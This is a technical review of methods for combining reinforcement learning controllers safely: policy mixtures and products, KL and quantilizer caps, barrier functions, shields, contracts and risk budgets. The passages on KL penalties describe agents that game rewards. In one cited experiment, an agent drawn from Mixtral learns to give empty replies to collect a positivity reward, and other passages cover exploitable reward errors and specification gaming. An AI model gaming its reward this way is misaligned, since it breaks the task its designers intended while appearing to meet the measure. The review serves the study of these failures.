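| Equal mixture | 1% | 10 | 0.01 |
| Product for the average reward | 5% | 48 | 0.14 |
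| Product for the summed reward | 72% | 718 | 4.37 |

The product for the summed reward breaks every limit that the tuned models met. The product for the average reward is closer to the reference model in KL divergence than either tuned model but gives the harmful response five times as often, so a smaller KL divergence does not guarantee a safer model.

Products have one advantage over mixtures, which is that either policy can veto an action by giving it a probability of exactly zero. The veto also covers outcomes that take several steps. If one policy can never reach an outcome, every path to that outcome contains a step that the policy never takes, so the product never takes that step either. However, the two policies can together veto every action, which leaves the product undefined. This happens, for example, if one policy never goes left, the other never goes right, and there is no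 third option.

Soft policies rarely have such a veto, because the Boltzmann formula gives a positive probability to every action that the reference policy might take. A very low probability does not rule out an action, because the product depends on how that probability compares with those of the alternatives.

A ban in the reference policy or passive dynamics is more reliable, because it holds for any goals and weights. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about KL penalties in general. An outcome that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible under any policy with finite KL divergence from it.

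### Switching between safe controllers

GPI can combine actions from different stored policies along one path, so a bad event can occur even if it has probability zero under every stored policy. Suppose one cleaning policy uses bleach on the floor and then stops, while another uses ammonia on the windows and then stops. A new task rewards both a clean floor and clean windows. GPI uses the bleach and then switches to the second policy, which earns both rewards but fills the room with toxic gas. The theorem still holds, because the reward does not include the gas and the return is higher than that of either stored policy.

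Control engineers have studied a related problem in systems that switch between several sets of dynamics. A system is stable if it returns to its target after a disturbance. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, point out that switching between stable systems can send the state further and further from the target.

TalTech's *Stability of Hybrid Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with two controllers that both bring a point (x, y) to the origin:

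Controller 1: dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −100x − y

Controller 2: dx/dt = −x + 100y, dy/dt = −10x − y

Under either controller alone, the point spirals inwards and gets 18% closer to the origin with each turn. But the spirals are stretched, one vertically and the other horizontally. The switching rule uses controller 1 where x and y have opposite signs and controller 2 where they have the same sign. A point starting on the x-axis then follows only the part of each spiral that leads outwards. Each quarter turn roughly triples its distance from the origin, and a full turn multiplies it by 82. If the two controllers swap places, each quarter turn instead reduces the distance to 30% of its previous value.

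GPI would not produce the outward spiral if the reward included an undiscounted penalty for distance from the origin. The total penalty would be infinite on the spiral and finite under either controller, which would contradict the guarantee. The combined controller can be unstable when the stored controllers are stable but the new reward does not measure stability.

One remedy is to switch slowly. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues note in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that a system stays stable if it spends long enough with each stable controller before switching. In the example, either controller can temporarily multiply the distance by at most √10, while the decay multiplies it by exp(−t). Waiting more than 1.15 time units, or almost six turns, between switches is therefore enough to keep the system stable.

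Another remedy allows switching at any time but restricts the choice of controllers. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a kind of energy that is zero at the target and falls as the controller brings the system closer. If the same function falls under every controller, no sequence of switches can make it rise. For linear controllers with matrices A_i, engineers usually look for a function xᵀPx, with P positive definite, such that

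A_iᵀP + PA_i is negative definite for every i

Two controllers can each have a Lyapunov function without sharing one, as in the spiral example. But the lack of a shared quadratic Lyapunov function does not prove that switching can cause instability. Lin and Antsaklis give a pair of linear systems that have no such function but are stable under any switching.

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, build such a set of controllers for a hovering quadcopter. The controllers all share one Lyapunov function, and the safe set is the set of states where this function is below a chosen limit. A learning agent can switch freely between the controllers, even while exploring, and the quadcopter stays in the safe set as long as the model of the quadcopter is accurate and its motors do not reach their limits. Safety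 here means only that the tracking errors stay within given bounds. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that requiring one shared function excludes some controllers that would be acceptable on their own.

*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) compares ways of choosing controllers from a set of this kind, with 40 simulated flights for each. The choice of controllers affected efficiency much more than safety, as the theory predicts. A policy that made 10% of its choices at random switched controllers 206 times on average and had an average reward of −1,914, compared with 987 switches and −2,353 for a completely random policy. For every policy tested, the average peak pitch angle was between 0.170 and 0.174 radians, and the worst was between 0.314 and 0.328.

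### How much protection a cap gives

A mixture preserves several kinds of cap, which give different guarantees. A density ratio of at most 10 limits the KL divergence to log 10, or about 2.3, and the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (density ratio − 1)² under the default, to 9. But neither of those limits guarantees a density ratio of at most 10. The three limits therefore allow very different probabilities for a catastrophe that has a one-in-a-million chance under the default behavior.

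| Limit | Highest possible probability of the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 9 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence at most 2.3 | 20% |

Quantilizers use the strictest of these limits. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports, Jessica Taylor proposed them as a safer alternative to agents that maximize an imperfect measure of success. A q-quantilizer ranks the available actions by this measure and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the resulting cap:

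Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Here D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. With q = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. Choosing at random between several such quantilizers keeps this limit, but multiplying their probabilities may not. For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely actions, each of two quantilizers chooses from its own top 100. If only one action is in both sets, the product always picks it, which makes it 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution.

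Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward. The quantilizers performed the intended tasks better than agents that maximized the given reward. But they clearly did better than simple imitation of the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. The theoretical guarantee also requires an upper limit on benefits that the reward leaves out. Without that limit, large hidden benefits in the demonstrations could conceal equally large harms.

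A cap on each action is much weaker than a cap on the whole path, because ten actions that each become ten times as likely can make a path ten billion times as likely. The designer also has to find a trustworthy base distribution and decide how much risk to accept. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises both problems and warns that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails.

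KL penalties are far more common in practice. Cohen and colleagues show that they can fail when the base policy only imitates people the designer trusts. Suppose those people never press a certain button, but the model imitating them presses it 1% of the time. The model is a good imitation, because the KL divergence of the trusted behavior from the model is only 0.01. An agent that behaves exactly like the model has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the trusted behavior, because it sometimes presses the button.

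The problem is worse in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that weighs every computer program as an explanation of human behavior and favors short programs. One such explanation is that people behave as usual until some new event occurs and then maximize the agent's reward. Observations made before the event cannot distinguish this from the ordinary explanation, that people keep behaving as usual. If the reward-maximizing explanation takes Δ more bits to describe, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the ordinary one. An agent can then switch to maximizing its reward after the event with a KL divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits. More training data helps only by making simple, unprecedented events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly.

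The ideal imitator cannot be computed, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral supplied both the student's replies and the agent's base policy. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, the unit of KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms.

With 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, which counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the beginning, because once the transcript contained a few empty replies, Mixtral predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the agent gave empty replies less consistently. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat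 agent 89% of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make a behavior certain if the base policy produces it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have such a silent teacher, so the agent was probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral. When they lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, the silence did not become less frequent, and with 20 nats it became more frequent. They therefore recommend monitoring the total KL divergence rather than the divergence per token. The experiment confirms that an agent can redirect a model towards a simple, unwanted behavior with a small KL budget, but it does not test the claim about reward maximization after a new event.

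One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people would give it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If one of those models is correct, a limit on KL divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people themselves. No one yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and the agent sometimes has to wait for a person.

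A KL penalty can also fail because of errors in the reward. Raising the probability of a response from p to a larger value P adds roughly P log(P/p) to the KL divergence, which grows only slowly as p shrinks. If the rewards for extremely rare responses are extremely overestimated, the gain in reward can outweigh the added penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when large errors are common enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards without being any more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured did not appear to have such errors, but they warn that future ones might.

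*Correlated Proxies* (2024) replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Under the paper's definition of a misleading reward, this provably improves the true reward. In experiments, the new penalty often led to higher true rewards than KL, and the results depended less on the penalty's strength. Since the visit frequencies of a mixture of paths are the weighted average of its components' frequencies, a cap of this kind that holds for every component also holds for the controller built by summing their desirability functions.

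### Randomness and failure penalties

Entropy regularization, which gives an agent a bonus for acting randomly, can also help it avoid failure. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) call an action viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. The bonus favors states with many viable actions, because the agent can vary its behavior there without risking failure. In a grid with a cliff, raising the temperature, which sets the size of the bonus, kept the most likely path further from the edge.

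The soft policy still has a positive probability of stepping off. A large enough penalty for failure can push the probability of every such action below any chosen limit δ, but not to zero. A 0.1% chance per step gives a 63% chance of stepping off at least once in 1,000 steps. Massiani and colleagues also prove that a large enough finite penalty makes the policy's mode safe, where the mode always takes the most likely action. The required penalty depends on the temperature, and any fixed penalty becomes too small at a high enough temperature.

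Two simulated robots ran the modes of trained policies under random disturbances that had been absent during training. The first robot had to lean a pendulum to one side without letting it fall. With disturbances of up to half the maximum control input, it succeeded 16% of the time after training at a temperature of 0.1, and every time after training at 0.5. With disturbances of up to the same fraction of the maximum input, a hopping robot avoided falling 31% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 92% of the time at 0.8, though its results varied widely between training runs. At high temperatures, some of the robots learned to stand still, which was safe but did not accomplish the task.

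Combining controllers does not always preserve this robustness. In the steering example, the most likely action under each component policy avoids the obstacle, but the most likely action under the averaged policy steers straight into it. Averaging also weakens any penalty that only one component has. Suppose a failure penalty of 10 applies to an action that is otherwise as good as a safe one. At a temperature of 1, the agent picks the penalized action about once for every 22,000 times it picks the safe one. If the other component has no such penalty, averaging reduces the penalty to 5, and the agent picks the penalized action about once for every 148 times it picks the safe one. Including the full penalty in every component prevents this.

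## Controllers assembled from certified parts

A failure penalty discourages accidents, but a soft policy can still cause them. Control engineers often add a separate rule that every action must obey, regardless of reward, and prove that a system obeying it stays safe. This proof serves as a certificate. When a designer combines certified controllers, some certificates still hold, but others have to be established again for the combination.

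### Barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) is zero or positive at every safe state and negative everywhere else. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, compares its role in proving safety to that of a Lyapunov function in proving stability. For a system dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, give the condition that the action u must satisfy:

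dh/dt = ∇h(x)·( f(x) + g(x)u ) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and must not decrease. Further inside, h may decrease, but the maximum rate shrinks as h approaches zero. Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall in meters, and α(h) = h. The robot may approach at up to 2 meters per second when it is 2 meters away, but only 0.5 meters per second when it is half a meter away, so it never reaches the wall.

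If a controller might break the condition, a safety filter can enforce it by replacing each proposed action with the nearest permitted one. If the robot 2 meters from the wall tries to approach at 3 meters per second, the filter slows it to 2 meters per second. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes using barrier functions on an F-16 jet.

The condition is linear in u, so it holds for a mixture of actions if it holds for each of them. Take weights m_k that are non-negative and add up to one. Then

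∇h·( f + g Σ m_k u_k ) = Σ m_k ∇h·( f + g u_k ) ≥ −α(h)

Todorov's continuous-time controller is a mixture of this kind, so it satisfies any barrier condition that all its components satisfy. The same argument works with fixed weights instead of the ones his formula gives, and with components that are far from optimal. However, the bound on collision probability from mixing whole paths requires the exact weights.

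A shared barrier also changes the earlier example in which one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right. If both policies have to slow down as they approach, their average does too. A vehicle following the average heads straight for the obstacle but never hits it, though it may never get past it either.

### Drones with a safety filter

A team of drones has too many joint states to solve as one problem. If each of five drones can be in ten positions, the team has 100,000 joint states. *Distributed Algorithms for Linearly-Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Wan, Gahlawat and colleagues, 2021) gives each drone a smaller problem that includes only itself and its neighbors in the communication network. A drone with one neighbor then has 100 joint states. Each drone solves for the best joint action of its group but carries out only its own part,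 while its neighbors may be following solutions to other groups' problems. The result is usually suboptimal for the team unless every drone can communicate with every other.

Each local problem is linearly solvable, so superposition applies. *Compositionality of Linearly Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Song, Wan and colleagues, 2020) proves this in discrete and continuous time, but without a safety certificate. *Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Song, Wan and colleagues, 2021) adds the certificate. Its method filters each component controller's action, mixes the filtered actions using desirability weights, and filters the mixture again.

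The barrier for each obstacle starts from a function equal to the squared distance between the drone and the obstacle's center, minus the square of the obstacle's radius plus a safety margin. The drone controls its acceleration and turning rate, which affect this function only by changing the drone's velocity. Song and colleagues therefore define a second function, equal to the first plus its rate of change, and apply the barrier condition to that. As long as the second function stays non-negative, the first can't fall fast enough to become negative.

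In simulation, three drones flew past two obstacles ten times without the filter and ten times with it. The running cost already penalized obstacles, but without the filter one drone still hit an obstacle in some runs. With the filter, every drone avoided the obstacles in all ten runs. Song and colleagues also varied the safety margin, and the filtered drones always stayed further from the obstacles than required.

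The certificate doesn't cover collisions between drones, because each barrier depends only on one drone's state and a fixed obstacle. Some of the drones are even penalized for flying too far apart. Wan and colleagues assume in their model that agents never collide.

### Safe, but no longer optimal

Song and colleagues call the filtered controller safe and optimal, but their optimality proof covers only the action before filtering. Because the filter only finds the nearest permitted action at each moment, it may stop a drone in front of a wide obstacle when the best safe plan would have been to turn earlier. Todorov's theorem also doesn't cover the filtered components, so mixing them with the original desirability weights isn't guaranteed to give an optimal controller.

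The composition was inexact even before filtering. In one test, the component tasks were to reach (35, 28) and (35, 14), and the new task was to reach the midpoint, (35, 21). The drone arrived only within an accepted margin of error. Song and colleagues explain that the desirability functions depend on time, which their composition can't account for, and that the combined controller doesn't correct for errors in the new states it reaches.

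The theorem also solves a different task from the one they wanted. Its final cost is a smoothed minimum of the old final costs, which rise linearly with distance from each target. Between the targets, each exp(−final cost) is a convex function of position, so their weighted sum is highest at one of the targets. The exact controller would therefore aim to finish at one of them rather than halfway between. The drone probably ended up near the middle because the two components had equal weights and their opposing actions largely canceled out.

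The safety proof has a more serious problem. Song and colleagues rely on a theorem from *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020), according to which a system with random noise stays safe with probability one if the expected rate of change of h is at least −h. So, Clark and Fan (2023), in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, show that this is false. (Clark had written the original paper.)

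Their counterexample is a particle that moves purely at random along a line. Positions of zero or more are safe, and h is the position. The expected rate of change of h is zero, so the condition holds, but the particle eventually leaves the safe region. If it starts at 1 and its variance grows by 1 per unit of time, it has a 32% chance of leaving within one unit of time and a 92% chance within 100.

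So and colleagues replace the condition with

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h² α(h)

where μ is the expected rate of change of h and σ is the strength of the noise in h. Only μ depends on the action, and it does so linearly, so mixing still preserves the condition. But the required push away from the edge grows without limit as h approaches zero. With σ = 1, it is about 10 at h = 0.1 and about 100 at h = 0.01. A drone with limited motors cannot satisfy this all the way to the edge. A push that grows too slowly isn't enough either, even if it has no upper limit. So and colleagues prove that one proportional to 1/√h, with constant noise, still leaves a chance of reaching the edge.

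Song and colleagues' simulations therefore show that the filter helps when noise is small, but the drones are not guaranteed to stay safe with probability one. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) proposes a barrier for evaluating the probability of staying safe, a more realistic aim for a machine with limited power.

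### Combining the safety rules themselves

Mixing preserves a barrier condition only if every component obeys that same condition. If one controller avoids obstacle A and another avoids obstacle B, their mixture may hit either. Filtering the mixture against both barriers prevents this only when some action satisfies both. Suppose a plane flies at constant speed into a canyon that narrows to a point. Turning away from either wall takes it toward the other, so it can't avoid both. Molnar and Ames derive the exact condition under which several barriers always leave at least one permitted action.

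They also combine barriers into a single function. To stay clear of a rectangular obstacle, for example, a robot must be to the left of it, to the right of it, above it or below it. With a barrier h_i for each of these four options, the combined barrier is

h = (1/κ) log Σ exp(κ h_i)

The log-sum-exp is used again here, as a smoothed maximum of the h_i. It overstates the true maximum by at most log(4)/κ, or 0.69 for κ = 2, so the robot could hit a corner of the obstacle. Subtracting a buffer prevents this. In simulation, Molnar and Ames used κ = 2 and a buffer of log(2)/κ, since only two barriers meet at each corner. The robot reached its goal safely. With a larger κ, the smoothed boundary follows the corners more closely, but the control changes more abruptly.

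A smoothed minimum combines several requirements into one function. It never exceeds the true minimum, so any error is on the cautious side. Nested formulas cover any combination of "and" and "or". The combined function is a valid barrier only if some action can always satisfy its condition, and this must still be checked.

Shielding enforces safety in a similar way in reinforcement learning. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) explains that a shield typically lets the agent take only safe actions and gives it a negative reward whenever the shield has to intervene. If several policies share one shield, choosing at random among their permitted actions never produces a forbidden one. When each policy has its own shield, however, one shield may forbid an action that another permits, and together they may forbid every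 action, just as conflicting barriers can.

Leahy and colleagues use penalties. They extend the Boolean task algebra to cover the regions an agent passes through as well as the one where it stops. A multiplier C sets how far the agent should go out of its way to avoid an unwanted region. Suppose an ordinary step has a penalty of 0.1 and C is 50. A step through an unwanted region then has a penalty of 5, as much as 50 ordinary steps, and a step through a region the designer has marked as especially bad has a penalty of 250.

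The agent can therefore take a long detour around a dangerous region, but it will cross the region if there is no other way to the goal. Leahy and colleagues intend this, since they prioritize reaching the goal over minimizing violations. The method is thus better suited to preferences, such as keeping a truck with hazardous cargo out of certain neighborhoods, than to limits the agent must never break. Their correctness proofs assume deterministic transitions.

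### Contracts between successive parts

When controllers run one after another, the designer can give each one a contract. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) defines each controller by its entry conditions, exit conditions and time limit. The contract requires the controller to reach an exit condition within the time limit, with at least a stated probability, from every state that meets its entry conditions. One controller can follow another if every exit state of the first meets the entry conditions of the second.

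The guarantees then multiply. If three parts each succeed with probability at least 0.95, the whole sequence succeeds with probability at least

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

To reach 0.95 overall, each of the three would need about 0.983. The calculation doesn't require failures to be independent, because each contract holds from every permitted starting state, whatever happened before.

A part's contract applies only if the part starts within its entry conditions. A robot that has learned to cross a room from a near standstill may crash every time if the previous part delivers it to the door at full speed, even though both parts passed their tests. Neary and colleagues include speed in the entry conditions in one experiment, where a ball rolls through a labyrinth. The ball must arrive within half a meter of a given point, moving no faster than half a meter per second.

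As with mixtures of controllers, an average over starting states isn't enough, because the previous part may always end in the one entry state from which the next part fails.

The theorem requires the lowest success rate from any entry state, but in their experiments Neary and colleagues estimate each rate from 300 runs with randomly chosen entry states, which measures the average. Even if the rate were the same from every entry state, 300 runs would leave some uncertainty. By Hoeffding's inequality, which they suggest for this purpose, an observed rate of 0.95 supports a lower limit of only 0.88 at 95% confidence. For three such parts, the guaranteed success rate is then 0.68 rather than 0.857. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, but the predicted success rates closely matched the measured ones.

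The main test was a labyrinth with 1,600 states, lava in some rooms, and a 10% chance that an action would have the effect of a different one. The goal was to get through with probability at least 0.95. A planner treats each part as a single action that either succeeds or fails, and works out how reliable each part must be. It first chose the shortest route, through the lava rooms. One part on this route had to reach 0.97 but had reached only 0.88 when its training budget ran out. Improving the other parts could not bring the route up to 0.95, since the whole route can't be certified above its least reliable part.

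The planner therefore switched to a longer route that avoided the lava. This route had five parts, each of which had to succeed 99% of the time, giving 0.99⁵ = 0.951 for the whole route. The finished system met the target after fewer than two million training steps, whereas training one policy for the whole labyrinth took about 30 million. Neary and colleagues note that the comparison is unfair, because the designer had already told their system where each part should begin and end. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the framework to parts that observe only some of the state.

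### Dividing a risk budget

A contract is either met or violated, but some violations are worse than others. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) measures each agent's violation by a loss, such as how close a drone came to an obstacle. The loss of a sequence of agents is the largest loss of any agent in it. Given a risk budget of, say, 10%, the paper looks for the sequence whose loss stays within the lowest possible limit in at least 90% of runs.

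They divide the budget among the agents. If two agents each exceed the limit at most 5% of the time, one or both do so at most 10% of the time, whether or not their failures are related. For three parts that each fail 5% of the time, the same reasoning gives a success rate of at least 0.85, slightly below the 0.857 from multiplying contracts.

Dividing the budget equally is often wasteful, so the algorithm searches for a better division. It works through the network of possible sequences step by step instead of testing every complete sequence separately. In a navigation task with eight agents, it gave one agent 23% of the budget and another none. If the losses are independent, the method is nearly optimal. With unlimited samples and a 10% budget, the limit it reports is no higher than the loss that the best sequence exceeds 9.5% of the time.

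In tests with agents trained by reinforcement learning, the algorithm always found the same best sequence as an exhaustive search. On 10,000 new runs with a 10% budget, losses exceeded the reported limit about 9% of the time. The guarantee for a finite number of samples is much weaker. For the eight-agent task, with 10,000 samples and 100 budget levels, the paper's formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that losses will exceed the limit in at most about 36% of runs.

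Correlated losses make the division too cautious but not unsafe. In an artificial test, the estimates stayed reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 and became poor when the losses were perfectly correlated.

Shabadi and Alur's method uses only sample runs of each agent, so it can also apply to language models, although they didn't test any. But each agent's risk depends on the states or texts it receives from the agents before it, so a designer who replaces an early agent must test the later ones again. Neary and colleagues' contracts avoid this by covering every entry state, but they are harder to verify.

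### Commands and the controller that follows them

Parts can also work at the same time, with one giving commands and the other carrying them out. A quadcopter moves sideways by tilting, so its position depends on its tilt, but not the reverse. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) train a policy on a simpler model in which the policy can set the tilt directly. On the full system, a separate controller moves the real tilt toward the commanded one.

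Suppose the policy stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ in the simple model. The guarantee for the full system is

P(safe) ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − ρ)

Here e₀ is the initial tracking error, D is the total expected change in the commands over the flight, and β measures how much error each change causes. The controller leaves at most a fraction ρ of the error after each step, so an error contributes at most 1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ) times its original size over the whole flight. L measures how much a tracking error can change the probabilities of the next position and velocity.

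For example, let δ = 0.025, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0, β = 0.5 and D = 1. A controller that halves the error at each step gives a guarantee of 0.875, while one that removes only a tenth gives 0.475. The guarantee also weakens on longer flights if the policy keeps changing its commands, because D keeps growing.

Rabiei and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter that had to reach a point on the edge of the safe region without crossing it, so any overshoot counted as a failure. They varied the speed and damping of the tracking controller and ran 100 flights with each setting. Only slow, poorly damped controllers failed, and these also had the largest tracking errors. Every other setting had no failures in 100 flights, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence. These tests support the link between tracking and safety, but they don't check the numerical bound. Rabiei and colleagues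 found it hard to isolate the effect of changing commands, because the commands depend on how the quadcopter responds.

### What each certificate relies on

| Work | What the certificate covers | What someone must supply | Role of composing optimal controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Each drone avoiding fixed obstacles, though the proof fails under noise | Dynamics, noise level and obstacle positions | Proposes the action that the filter corrects |
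| Molnar and Ames | Staying within combined limits on the state | Dynamics and a barrier for each limit | None |
| Leahy and colleagues | Crossing as few unwanted regions as possible | Labels for regions and large enough penalties | Selects the route, using penalties learned in each part |
| Neary and colleagues | Probability of completing a sequence | Entry and exit conditions, and reliable success rates | None |
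| Shabadi and Alur | A loss limit that holds in most runs | A loss function and sample runs | None |
| Rabiei and colleagues | Probability of staying safe for a fixed time | A simplified model and limits on tracking error | None |

Only Song and colleagues use Todorov's superposition, and their safety argument would also work with any other way of proposing actions, since the filter needs only the dynamics and the barrier. Leahy and colleagues rely more on composition because the Boolean rules carry the penalties from the old tasks into the new one, but these penalties only discourage unsafe actions and don't rule them out.

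If the drones' component controllers had been exact solutions with the same running costs and exits, the bound from mixing whole paths would have provided a certificate even without a filter. But that certificate would have covered reaching either of the two old targets, not the point halfway between them.
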